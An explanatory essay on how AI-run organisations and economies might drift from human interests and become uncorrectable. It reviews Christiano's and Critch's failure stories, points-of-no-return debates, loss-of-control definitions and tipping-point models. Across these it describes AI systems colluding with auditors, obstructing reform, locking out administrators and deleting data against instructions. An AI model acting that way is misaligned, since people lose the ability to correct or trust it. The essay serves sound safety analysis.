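# When an AI-run system that has drifted from human interests can no longer be corrected

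## How an AI-run system could drift and stay uncorrected

An AI-run system is an organisation, market or public service in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions. People set up such a system for a purpose, but its effects can later drift from that purpose. Human-run institutions drift too, but someone usually notices and corrects them, with some difficulty. Several researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm, have argued that an AI-run system could drift until nobody can correct it. On their account, people might see the problem clearly and still be unable to correct it. They might have lost the skill to do the work themselves, or be unable to go without the service while they rebuilt it. Those who profit from the system might block them, or AI systems might control the tools needed to change it.

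### A benefits office that meets its targets

Suppose a regional government replaces most of the caseworkers in its disability benefits office with AI systems that read applications, ask for documents, decide claims and answer the telephone. The government wants people who cannot work to get support, but it cannot directly measure whether they do. It can measure days to a decision, cost per claim, and the share of refusals that a tribunal overturns, so it makes those figures the target. All three improve in the first year, and much of the improvement is real. A simple claim that used to take weeks, for example, now takes a day.

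The operators keep adjusting the system in whatever way improves the figures. Asking applicants for one more document helps because some give up at that stage. An abandoned claim costs almost nothing, and nobody can appeal against a refusal that the office never issued. It also helps to word refusal letters so that an appeal looks hopeless. No one planned either practice, and neither requires an AI system that wants to harm claimants. The operators arrive at them by trial and error because they work. The applicants who drop out are often the most ill, since chasing paperwork is hardest for them.

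Evidence of this would come slowly. The office's statistics cover the claims it decides and leave out the people who gave up. Their trouble appears months later as rent arrears or emergency hospital admissions, and the landlords and doctors who see it have no reason to connect it with a request for a document. If the operators also try to reduce complaints, those fall too. Anyone who reports the problem has only a handful of stories to set against statistics that all look good.

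Official figures have become inaccurate like this without any AI. US police departments use CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its numbers affect officers' pay and promotion. Sam Clarke (2020) recounts in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that it made cities much safer at first, but that officers then began to under-report crime. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke thought the misreporting was discovered because human institutions are fairly easy to see into, and that machine-learning systems might be harder. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under Clarke's post. Shah thought machine-learning systems were far easier to interpret than people, so replacing staff one for one should not make misconduct harder to catch. But Shah granted that a single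 system replacing a whole institution would probably be more opaque than the institution. The benefits office could be more or less opaque than a human-run one, depending on whether its AI systems keep separate jobs and write to each other in plain language.

An existing American programme has some of the office's features. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance that mainly covers older people, has required advance approval for certain treatments in six states, and private companies use AI to review the requests. The trial, called WISeR, is due to run for six years. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, allows the companies to earn a share of the savings attributable to their reviews, including payment for requests they turn down. Think Global Health, a health policy outlet, reported that patients have had trouble getting care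 on time since the trial began.

WISeR is still a long way from an AI-run system. According to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, a human clinician must give a second opinion before any AI-based refusal, and companies that refuse wrongly can lose money or their place in the trial. About 207,500 patients in the six states used the affected treatments in 2024, so KFF expected a modest effect in the first year. WISeR resembles the imaginary office in its incentives, because a company earns money from a refusal straight away and is penalised for a wrong one only if an audit or an appeal catches it.

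### Divergence, correction and whose interests count

*Divergence* is the gap between what an AI-run system brings about and what the people affected by it want. In the benefits office, it consists mostly of people who should have received support but didn't.

*Correction* means changing, replacing or withdrawing the system so that the divergence shrinks. The government could add abandoned claims to the targets, buy a different system, or go back to caseworkers. It does not count as correction if the divergence shrinks only because claimants have learned to expect less.

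Evidence of a divergence becomes *corrective feedback* when it reaches people who can act on it. A food bank volunteer who spots the pattern has evidence, but that evidence must reach a minister, a judge or someone else who can change the office. In one real case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is suing for records of the WISeR trial because, it says, little is known about the AI systems the companies use.

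"Human interests" here are the interests of the people a system affects, and those people disagree. Claimants want their payments, taxpayers want low costs, and an applicant with a simple claim may be delighted with the office that drove a sicker neighbour away. Medicare's reviewers face the same conflict between cutting waste and giving patients access to care. The disagreement doesn't always come from self-interest. Clarke gave predictive policing software that is biased against people of colour as a clear example of a measurable target displacing a better one. Shah asked whether people would really prefer, on reflection, more crime and higher costs with only human bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that one should also consider the chance that using the software now would entrench it. Anyone who claims that a system has diverged therefore needs to say whose wants it is failing.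 The writers below mostly had in mind divergences that are bad for nearly everyone.

In late 2026, AI assists organisations far more often than it runs them. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts official data in which 40.7% of US firms with 250 or more employees used AI in some business function. But nine in ten of the executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Some plans go much further, including the United Arab Emirates' goal, announced by the Dubai Media Office, of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to autonomous AI within two years. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 partner organisations had joined the effort by November.

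### Christiano's slow catastrophe

If a whole economy worked like the benefits office, the result would resemble the scenario that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). He assumed that society deploys AI widely without having solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Machine learning is good at any goal that can be measured quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep those that score well. This makes it easier to train AI to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. So people give AI systems measurable proxies, such as profit in place of value to customers, or a reported sense of security in place of safety. These proxies work well for a while, but eventually they stop matching the goals they stood for.

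At first people cope by improving bad proxies and forbidding the worst abuses. The argument depends on this repair work becoming too hard for unaided human reasoning as the world grows more complicated. People then hand that work to AI systems too, with its own measurable goal. In the benefits office, the government would use an AI auditor and score it on how few scandals reach the press. In Christiano's account, great numbers of systems pursuing simple goals eventually work against any large attempt at reform, because reform would lower their scores. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They really do get richer for a time, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

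The second part of the same essay describes a sudden version, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until so many fail together that society cannot recover. It also notes that because precautions are expensive, governments may wait for a clear warning before paying for them. But if engineers are good at fixing small failures, a medium-sized failure that would provide this warning may never happen.

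Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the breakdown of feedback in more detail. People can no longer judge factory designs or investments on their merits, so they judge by results. Early on, they discover that an AI adviser has put a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and that a factory has colluded with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. They fix these problems by penalising any result that later turns out to be false, and by adding cameras and auditors of auditors. Eventually the monitoring becomes as hard to understand as the economy. AI auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem they cannot explain, while the others report none, and people stop listening to both. For some time the public could still shut everything down, but no country dares to do it alone.

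Christiano did not present these stories as forecasts. In the 2021 story, he deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also came to think that bad proxies would not stay in place on their own. A commenter under the 2019 essay quotes his later remark that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". This view brings him closer to Carl Shulman, who had objected in 2019 that such scenarios end with AI in control of military force.

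### Critch's production web

In Christiano's scenarios, people struggle to establish that anything is wrong. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the researcher Andrew Critch imagines a case in which they establish it too late to act. Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends more profitable decisions, and firms that hold back become less competitive. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that can run without outside inputs. Goods become very cheap. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity", and competition law doesn't help because it covers harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are "pervasive, well-defended,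 and intertwined with our basic needs", and nobody can stop the companies. In one variant, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to live.

Critch told the story several ways, with managers automated first or engineers first, to show that the details hardly matter. Competition to produce more keeps the process going whichever firm takes each step, so fixing or closing one company leaves the course unchanged. This anticipates what later writers call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over economy, culture and state. Competition explains why people leave the running of companies to AI, but not why the AI systems then pursue other goals, since a company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could also automate fully,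 join the same network and produce about as efficiently. To explain those goals, Critch relies on objectives that came out of training and that nobody can read.

### Clarke's reasons why the course might not reverse

Clarke thought Christiano's essay didn't explain why people would not simply stop before it was too late. The 2020 post explains this with five mechanisms. The table applies them to the benefits office and matches them to the four mechanisms that later sections examine.

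| Clarke's mechanism | In the benefits office | Corresponding mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | A region that rehires caseworkers pays more per claim than its neighbours, and its minister answers for it at the next election | None alone; it speeds up adoption and so feeds all four |
| Regulatory capture | The supplier lobbies against a rule that would make it count abandoned claims | Resistance by those who benefit |
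| Genuine ambiguity | Decisions really are faster, so reasonable people doubt that anything is wrong | None alone; it weakens corrective feedback |
| Dependency and deskilling | Payments stop if the system stops, and nobody trains caseworkers any more | Dependence of critical services; loss of human skills |
| Opposition to taking back influence | The system hides the harm or obstructs the change | AI control over the means of correction |

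Clarke treated dependency and deskilling together, but they can occur separately. An office might keep a hundred trained caseworkers but be unable to suspend payments for the month they would need to take over. Another might manage the month without payments but have nobody left who knows the rules. Clarke illustrated dependence by asking what would happen if research found that using electricity would make the long-run future worse. People would modify the grid and try to refute the study, but they would almost certainly not give up electricity.

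The opposition Clarke had in mind could be quite modest. An AI police service that aims only to minimise the day's complaints might offer better protection to people who do not complain, even though it has no reason to plan a campaign against reform. A more general system could do more, for example by cutting funds for research into AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals.

Clarke thought the first three mechanisms in the table mostly delay a correction, while the last two could make the failure permanent. Shah agreed that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. There is some evidence that competitive pressure, at least, can ease. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a trade survey of firms that use autonomous AI agents. In August, 56% of them let the agents make some software changes without human review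 or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey. If the drop is real, firms were pulling back while it was still easy to do so.

Clarke offered three historical precedents as evidence that the mechanisms can hold. Farming arguably made people less healthy, but farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations they had too many people to feed, and too little knowledge of foraging, to go back. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had reason to sell land to the British for guns, since tribes without guns fared terribly, and trade did make Māori better off at first. By 1872 the settlers controlled much of the country's future and were using confiscation and war to keep that control. Climate change fits less well, as Clarke acknowledged, because its permanence comes from physics.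 Clarke chose all three as cases where the mechanisms had operated, called the result far from decisive, and left the search for cases where they had failed to operate to future work. Without such cases, the precedents cannot show how often a society in this position recovers.

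## What "too late" means: for whom, and by what means

In Critch's story, people become certain about the production web only after they have lost the power to stop it. That loss may come years before the disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over* (2020) that people who want to prevent the disaster should care about the earlier date.

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, was writing about career plans. The date that matters for these is the point of no return, when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Someone who expects an AI takeover in fifteen years would waste a long training if nothing they could do afterwards would change the outcome. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could come years before AI systems held political power.

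The essay gives three examples. In one, a superhuman AI system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who cannot be persuaded in time are about to release their own. An AI conquest might take years, yet Kokotajlo counts the outcome as settled. In another, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, and they make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. A third needs only AI that is good at persuasion. Public debate becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, or the people who worried about it lose the ability to think clearly.

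The profitable economy is the example closest to the benefits office, because no AI system in it resists anybody. In a follow-up, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo described a misaligned system that has to do almost as little. It wins if it can get its critics ignored, and the critics at that time were a small group of researchers writing blog posts. The system would only have to support the officials who already believed that its safety method had worked.

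The follow-up also gives a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth had not yet sped up. Kokotajlo thought non-Westerners could do little by then to change who would dominate the world, but he added a weaker version, that changing it would have been much harder in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500. The weaker version allows that they could still have changed it. Most of the places Europeans colonised were independent states by 1975, so whether 1700 was too late depends on how much time is allowed for a reversal and whether independence counts as one.

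### The falling ball and the net

In the comments under the 2020 essay, a critic agreed that people must act before the outcome arrives but objected that Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. The critic argued that the idea makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. If a ball is falling, for example, we can't say when it becomes too late to keep it from hitting the ground until we specify what is supposed to stop it.

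Suppose the only way to stop a falling one-kilogram ball is a net that breaks if the ball's momentum exceeds X kilogram-metres per second. The point of no return then comes X/9.8 seconds after the ball starts to fall. (The critic wrote X in units of force, but the calculation requires momentum.) A net rated at 19.6 allows two seconds, and one rated at 49 allows five. Because the point of no return depends on the net's strength, it would be a mistake to work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

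Kokotajlo accepted nearly all of this and replied that the essay had already tied the point to a "we", meaning a group that has some influence now and could come to have far less. The critic still thought that influence over real events is so complicated that there is probably just a long decline with no identifiable point. By the critic's reasoning, a pessimist about AI should even conclude that most of the chance has already gone. Some of it went when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

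Kokotajlo answered that the definition measures loss against the influence people have today, so earlier losses do not count. It becomes too late when what little influence they have left "mostly dries up". Both 2020 essays had also allowed that this could take years.

The critic seems right about the definition. If a group's chance of success falls steadily from 40% to zero over ten years, one person might put the point of no return at year five, when half the chance has gone, and another at year nine, and no further fact about the world would show who is right. A sharp date exists only if the chance drops suddenly, as it might at a tipping point, where a stable state disappears. But Kokotajlo's practical advice still holds, because a plan that first has an effect in year eleven is useless whichever date one picks.

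Another commenter noticed that if "could" is read loosely enough, there is never a point of no return, because people could always type in the code for a friendly superintelligence. They don't know what to type, so the means have to be things the group knows how to use or could learn in time. If people get better at understanding and controlling AI in the meantime, the point of no return will come later than a date worked out from today's knowledge.

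### A definition with four blanks

A point of no return can be defined as the last moment when a particular group, using particular means, could begin a correction and finish it by a set deadline, with losses it would accept. Applying this definition requires specifying the group, the means, the deadline and the acceptable losses. It also requires specifying what probability of success counts as "could", such as a better-than-even chance.

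In the benefits office example, whether it is too late to correct the system depends on whom the correction is for and how it would be made. Suppose the office switched to AI in month 0, and the extra document requests have been driving ill applicants away ever since. The figures here are invented.

The office's director can change the system's settings but has no budget for it. The supplier makes changes for free in the first year, and each change takes three months to test, so the director must start by month 9. The regional government wants caseworkers back before an election in month 48 and will not let payments stop for more than a month. Recruiting and training take 18 months, so the election date would allow a start as late as month 30, but the recruits need former caseworkers to teach them, and after month 24 too few of those would be willing to return. The national parliament has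 a cruder option. It can take over the office by law and pay every applicant a flat rate until a replacement is ready, accepting that some of the money will go to people who do not qualify. Parliament needs two years to do this and wants to finish within ten.

| Who corrects | Means | Acceptable cost | Deadline | Last month to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office director | Changed settings | Nothing beyond the contract | Month 12 | 9 |
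| Regional government | Return to caseworkers | One month without payments | Month 48 | 24 |
| National parliament | New law, flat-rate payments, replacement office | Payments to some who do not qualify | Month 120 | 96 |

In month 36, the director tells a reporter that nothing can be done, the member of parliament says that something can, and both are right. The dates can also move even if the AI system doesn't change. If the regional government were willing to pay a flat rate for a few months, it could open with inexperienced staff learning from the rulebook, and the last month in which it could start would go back to month 30.

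None of these dates helps an applicant who was evicted in month 8. Correction reduces the divergence from then on but does not repair harm already done, so an office can still be correctable long after it is too late for many of the people it failed.

*My AI Opinions* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, defines the point of no return broadly, as the point where humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or AI might control so much of government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. The definition covers all of humanity and any means of stopping the AI, whatever people would have to give up. Alexander gave even odds that this point comes within ten years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 25% chance that it takes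 more than fifty years, but called the numbers "hand-wavey".

The definition is conditional, so humanity could pass Alexander's point under AI systems that have no wish to harm anyone, and might never find out. Likewise, the regional government loses the ability to return the office to caseworkers in month 24 even if the AI systems are treating every claimant well. It then has no divergence to correct, but it has lost its protection against a later one.

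### Cannot switch it off, or will not

Gabriel Alfour, another writer on AI safety, distinguished two points of no return in 2025. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The soft one comes when people will not want to turn them off, for instance because the systems have become part of the economy, the military or people's romantic relationships. Alfour thought the soft point was roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

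The soft point plausibly comes first, since people can refuse to give up a system that has no intelligence, such as electricity in Clarke's example. The claim about irrecoverability is more doubtful. One reader replied that the soft point had clearly passed already. Another brought up GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying customers because people liked it. But OpenAI made both decisions, and restoring the model did not prevent the company from withdrawing it again.

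In a fuller version of the essay, Alfour had put the soft point of no return where people could in theory turn the systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. A third reader raised the main objection, that political will comes and goes, and questioned whether its absence should be called a point of no return. If AI wrecked the labour market, voters might elect a government hostile to it. China's leader might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and threaten war to get an agreement. The reader conceded that four years between elections is a very long time at the present pace of AI, and that none of these routes was pleasant or sure to work.

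Alfour blamed the essay's wording. The soft point was meant to describe a state in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern is left, not a time when nobody happens to want regulation.

This answers the objection, but it changes the claim. In the first version, switching the systems off would mean losing more than people will accept, so the problem is in the blank for acceptable losses. In the second, nobody is left who could decide to switch them off, whatever the losses, so the blank for who corrects stays empty. Capture like that might well be permanent. But it is a much stronger condition than reluctance and would probably take longer to arrive, so it is less obvious that the soft point comes first. Alfour and the reader disagreed about how far things had gone. Alfour thought a single G20 country could once have made a ban on superintelligence its own priority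 but no longer could, and the reader thought one still might.

Switching a system off is only one way to correct it. People who would never give up electricity have still replaced power stations and broken up power companies. Even if the regional government were unwilling to close the AI-run office for a day, it might still be able to make the supplier drop the extra document requests. So people may still be able to correct a system after it has passed the soft point of no return for switching it off. If a system does what people want, their unwillingness to switch it off does not indicate a problem.

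### Degrees of loss of control

Governments and AI companies mostly discuss this as "loss of control", and their definitions differ on whether control can be regained. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two definitions that large groups of experts negotiated. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions would meet the European definition, read literally, but not the International AI Safety Report's, because people could easily stop the agent. Stix and colleagues doubt that the European drafters meant to include such cases,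 since the code lists loss of control among risks with a significant effect on the whole EU market.

Stix and colleagues went through 130 publications to find out what researchers had in mind, and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The team placed these 12 on scales of severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again, which is close to the difference between correction and repair.

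They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* is harm that people can contain fairly easily and that stays below about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from the level at which a US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People have no clear path back to control, but they eventually pull the systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery is slow.

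"Uncorrectable" concerns persistence, and the report's evidence on that is thin. The scenarios rarely included how hard the harm would be to stop, so Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both scales. Their graph therefore cannot show a small harm that lasts forever or a huge one that ends in a week. Suppose the benefits office wrongly drives away 20,000 people who were each entitled to $10,000 a year. The loss would be $200 million a year and would pass $1.4 billion only after seven years. Until then, the harm would be classed by its cost as a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain, even if nobody could contain it.

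Slow cases of this kind mostly fall outside the study. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, and they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say, especially in advance, when control is lost. To measure persistence separately, one would have to fill in the four blanks by estimating how much time and money each group would need to stop the harm.

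### Impossible, too costly or not chosen

*Un-unpluggability*, an essay about systems that are hard to shut down, describes a meeting where policymakers asked whether people could "just unplug" an AI that became too dangerous. People might be unable to do so for three different reasons.

A correction is impossible for a group if nothing the group can do will work, whatever it is willing to sacrifice. Alfour's hard point is the clearest case for humanity as a whole, but corrections are often impossible for smaller groups. After month 12 of the invented example, no sacrifice would give the office's director power over the contract, because it belongs to the regional government.

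A correction is too harmful to use if it would work but would do more damage than the divergence. In month 36 the regional government could still end the divergence by closing the AI-run office, but disabled people would then go without payments for the year and a half it takes to train new staff. This would hurt far more people than it helped. A government can reduce such damage by preparing a substitute. It also matters who is harmed. If the main damage is the supplier's lost profit, claimants lose little, and the supplier's objections are a political obstacle.

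The remaining possibility is that people could make the correction without unacceptable losses but do not. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) makes this diagnosis of proposals to pause AI development. The group had earlier tried to promote a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks. It found that knowing what to do was easy compared with getting rival states to commit, especially if they had to share data or might lose a competitive advantage. A state that pauses alone may lose more than it can accept, while states that pause together might lose little. So a pause can be unacceptable for each state alone even when the states could choose it as a group.

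People also tend to say it is too late when they have given up on one particular means. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) holds that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance but can still govern it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo still proposes to slow it down, through a verified deal between the United States and China. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and that the present course will not provide it. He recommends the deal but does not predict that the two governments will agree to it. If they never do, historians may date the point of no return to a time when the governments could still have signed.

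"Uncorrectable" is best reserved for a divergence that no group of people, including governments acting together, could correct in time to help those affected without hurting them more than the divergence does. This covers cases where correction is impossible and cases where it would do too much harm, although the second kind may become correctable once a substitute exists. A divergence that people could correct but don't is *uncorrected*. This definition of "uncorrectable" is stricter than Kokotajlo's or Alfour's essays require, and it excludes Kokotajlo's profitable economy, where a legislature could still act if it wanted to. The strictness is useful because someone facing an uncorrected system should look for votes, allies or a treaty, and would miss that chance if they believed the system was uncorrectable.

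Alfour's captive will is the hard case because, from outside, it looks just like people freely deciding against a correction. Suppose ministers, the opposition and the courts all learn about the benefits office from AI systems that its supplier runs, and none of them can form an independent view. They could still legally close the office, but no one would be in a position to decide to, so the divergence would be uncorrectable in the full sense. A long run of decisions in the supplier's favour would not establish that their will was captive, since free people also decide in favour of suppliers. If a court ruled against the office and the office obeyed, that would be good evidence that their will was not captive.

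## Tipping points, thresholds and hysteresis

A slow decline does not always have a point of no return. Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office lose skill because AI systems take the difficult claims, and regain it just as readily when they handle those claims again. The regional government could then correct the office as easily in year twenty as in year two, although waiting would hurt claimants.

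A threshold can arise if the remaining experts also teach the recruits, because each departure then makes the next expert harder to replace. Below some number of experts, the office can no longer train caseworkers as fast as it loses them.

For a threshold to exist, the feedback must also be stronger than whatever opposes it. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) simulated a population whose members work either alone or with AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Those who rely on AI lose skill, which makes AI more attractive to them. But as more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and so less valuable. If skill loss outweighs this crowding, the population can settle into either little AI use and high skill or heavy AI use and low skill. If crowding outweighs skill loss, the population has only one stable state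 and no threshold, although people who use AI still lose skill.

### A lake that stayed murky

Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, was clear and full of water plants until the late 1960s. Sewage and farm run-off then raised its phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and algae replaced the plants. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus flowing in by about two thirds. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up the mud. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that the plants returned only when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre. The whole lake was clear again by 1996, after fishing crews removed much of the bream. Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone cannot prove what caused the recovery.

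A *tipping point* is the value of an outside condition at which a stable state disappears. Lake Veluwe's clear state disappeared at about 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre.

A *threshold* is a level of something within the system itself, past which the system no longer recovers on its own. With phosphorus at 0.15, the lake could be either clear or murky. A clear lake that lost a few plants would grow them back, but one that lost too many would turn murky and stay that way.

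*Hysteresis* means that undoing a cause does not undo its effect, because the system has settled into another stable state. Lowering phosphorus from 0.25 to 0.15 would not have cleared the murky lake, even though the lake had once been clear at 0.15.

Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, note that people often use "tipping point" and "threshold" interchangeably. The difference matters for correction because a system can pass its tipping point well before it crosses its threshold. For example, a lake polluted with phosphorus might never turn murky if managers cut the phosphorus while most of the plants are still alive.

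### Battu's model of adaptive capacity

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) applies the same mathematics to human skill. Adaptive capacity is the ability of a worker, firm or research team to deal with unfamiliar problems. Battu measures it as a number *z* between 0 and 1. People maintain it by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. In the benefits office, they might do this when they have to work out how a new law applies to an unusual claim.

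One equation describes how AI use, *a*, affects exploration, *s*:

s = 0.85 − 0.60a

Without AI, exploration is at 0.85 of its maximum. The substitution coefficient, which measures how much exploration AI replaces, is 0.60, so exploration falls to 0.25 at full AI use.

Another equation gives the rate at which capacity changes:

dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first part is regeneration, which grows with exploration at a rate set by the 4 and falls to zero as capacity approaches its maximum of 1. The second part is depreciation, the loss of unused skill, at a rate Battu sets to 1. The exponent 2 in z² makes rebuilding harder from a low base. If capacity is low, halving it cuts regeneration to about a quarter but depreciation only to a half. Battu assumes this because an hour of practice achieves more where there are mentors, working routines and existing knowledge.

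Capacity holds steady when regeneration equals depreciation. Apart from zero, this happens where

z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/4s

The left side peaks at 0.25, when *z* = 0.5. As exploration falls, the right side grows, and it reaches 0.25 at *s* = 0.5, which corresponds to AI use of 0.35/0.60, or about 0.583. Below that level of AI use, the equation has two solutions. The higher one is a stable state, and the lower one is the threshold. Above that level, the equation has no solutions and capacity falls towards zero wherever it starts, so AI use of about 0.583 is the tipping point.

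| AI use | Stable high capacity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 0.856 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.287 |
| 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | None | None |

Without AI, the right side is 0.15/3.4, or about 0.044, and the solutions are 0.954 and 0.046. If people stop using AI while capacity is above 0.046, capacity returns to 0.954. If they stop after it has fallen below 0.046, it keeps falling, even though AI use is back where it started. A lake model in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* sets the threshold for irreversible pollution in the same way, at the phosphorus level above which the lake would not recover even if no more phosphorus flowed in.

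The threshold rises with AI use, so an organisation can collapse without passing the tipping point. At AI use of 0.5, capacity is stable at 0.713. But if the organisation suddenly dismissed enough experts to cut capacity to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.287, capacity would keep falling. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, call this shock-induced tipping. They also describe ecosystems that withstand a slow change but collapse under a fast one.

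Another part of Battu's model suggests why people might not notice the decline. An organisation sits in a familiar routine like a ball in a valley, and it has to get over a ridge to reach a better one. How often it manages this depends on the height of the ridge, ΔV, and on capacity:

escape rate ≈ K exp(−κΔV/Dz)

Here κ measures how strongly the organisation is pulled back to its routine, D measures how much it experiments, and K changes much less than the exponential. Halving capacity squares the exponential part, for example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. As long as the work stays the same, nobody needs to leave the valley, and output may look excellent. The benefits office might discover what it has lost only when parliament changes the law.

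Battu also explains why people might adopt more AI than is best for society. They get the full benefit of faster work today, but part of the capacity they lose would have helped others, through mentoring or publicly shared reasoning.

### The window for correction

Suppose an organisation at its stable level of 0.954 suddenly raises AI use from zero to 0.8 and keeps it there. Exploration drops to 0.37, and capacity has no high level left to settle at. The time it takes to reach the threshold follows from Battu's equation:

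time = ∫ dz / [0.63z − 1.48z²(1 − z)], from z = 0.046 to z = 0.954

This window for correction lasts about 7.93 time units. The organisation is past its tipping point throughout, but it would recover if it stopped using AI at any moment before the window closes. Some ecosystems have a similar window. Hastings and colleagues mention coral reefs, where quick action could rescue a system that has already tipped. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2026) also warns against thinking of tipping as instantaneous and irreversible.

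People will use up part of the window before they learn that anything is wrong, and more of it while they arrange to do without the AI. So correction succeeds only if

delay before feedback + time needed to withdraw < window

If corrective feedback takes 5 time units and withdrawal takes 4, AI use ends at time 9, which is too late for the organisation to recover by itself. If feedback takes 3 units instead, AI use ends at time 7, just early enough. On the day of withdrawal, both organisations would look almost equally helpless, with capacity at about 0.025 in the late case and 0.077 in the early one. The early one is back to 0.9 about eight time units later. The late one keeps declining, but its capacity now takes nearly eight units to halve, which is much slower than before, so an observer could easily mistake the decline for stability.

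This condition assumes that AI use stays at 0.8 throughout the withdrawal and then stops all at once. Cutting it gradually gives people more time. If feedback takes 5 time units and people then reduce AI use steadily to zero over the next 4, capacity falls to about 0.10 and then recovers. If people are willing to reduce AI use only to 0.5, they have less time, because they must do so before capacity reaches 0.287, which takes 3.9 time units. So an organisation that plans to keep some of its AI systems has to act sooner than one prepared to give them all up.

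The window also shrinks as AI use rises further above the tipping point, from about 32 time units at AI use of 0.6 to 7.9 at 0.8 and 5.1 at 1.0. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, 2017) shows that, when the outside condition changes slowly, the largest safe excess over a tipping point is inversely proportional to the square of the time spent above it. Staying above it twice as long therefore allows only a quarter of the excess. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the safe time shrinks faster than this when the excess is large. Battu's model roughly follows the inverse-square rule. AI use of 0.8 exceeds the tipping point by thirteen times as much as 0.6 does, and the window is about a quarter as long, compared with a little more than a quarter under the rule.

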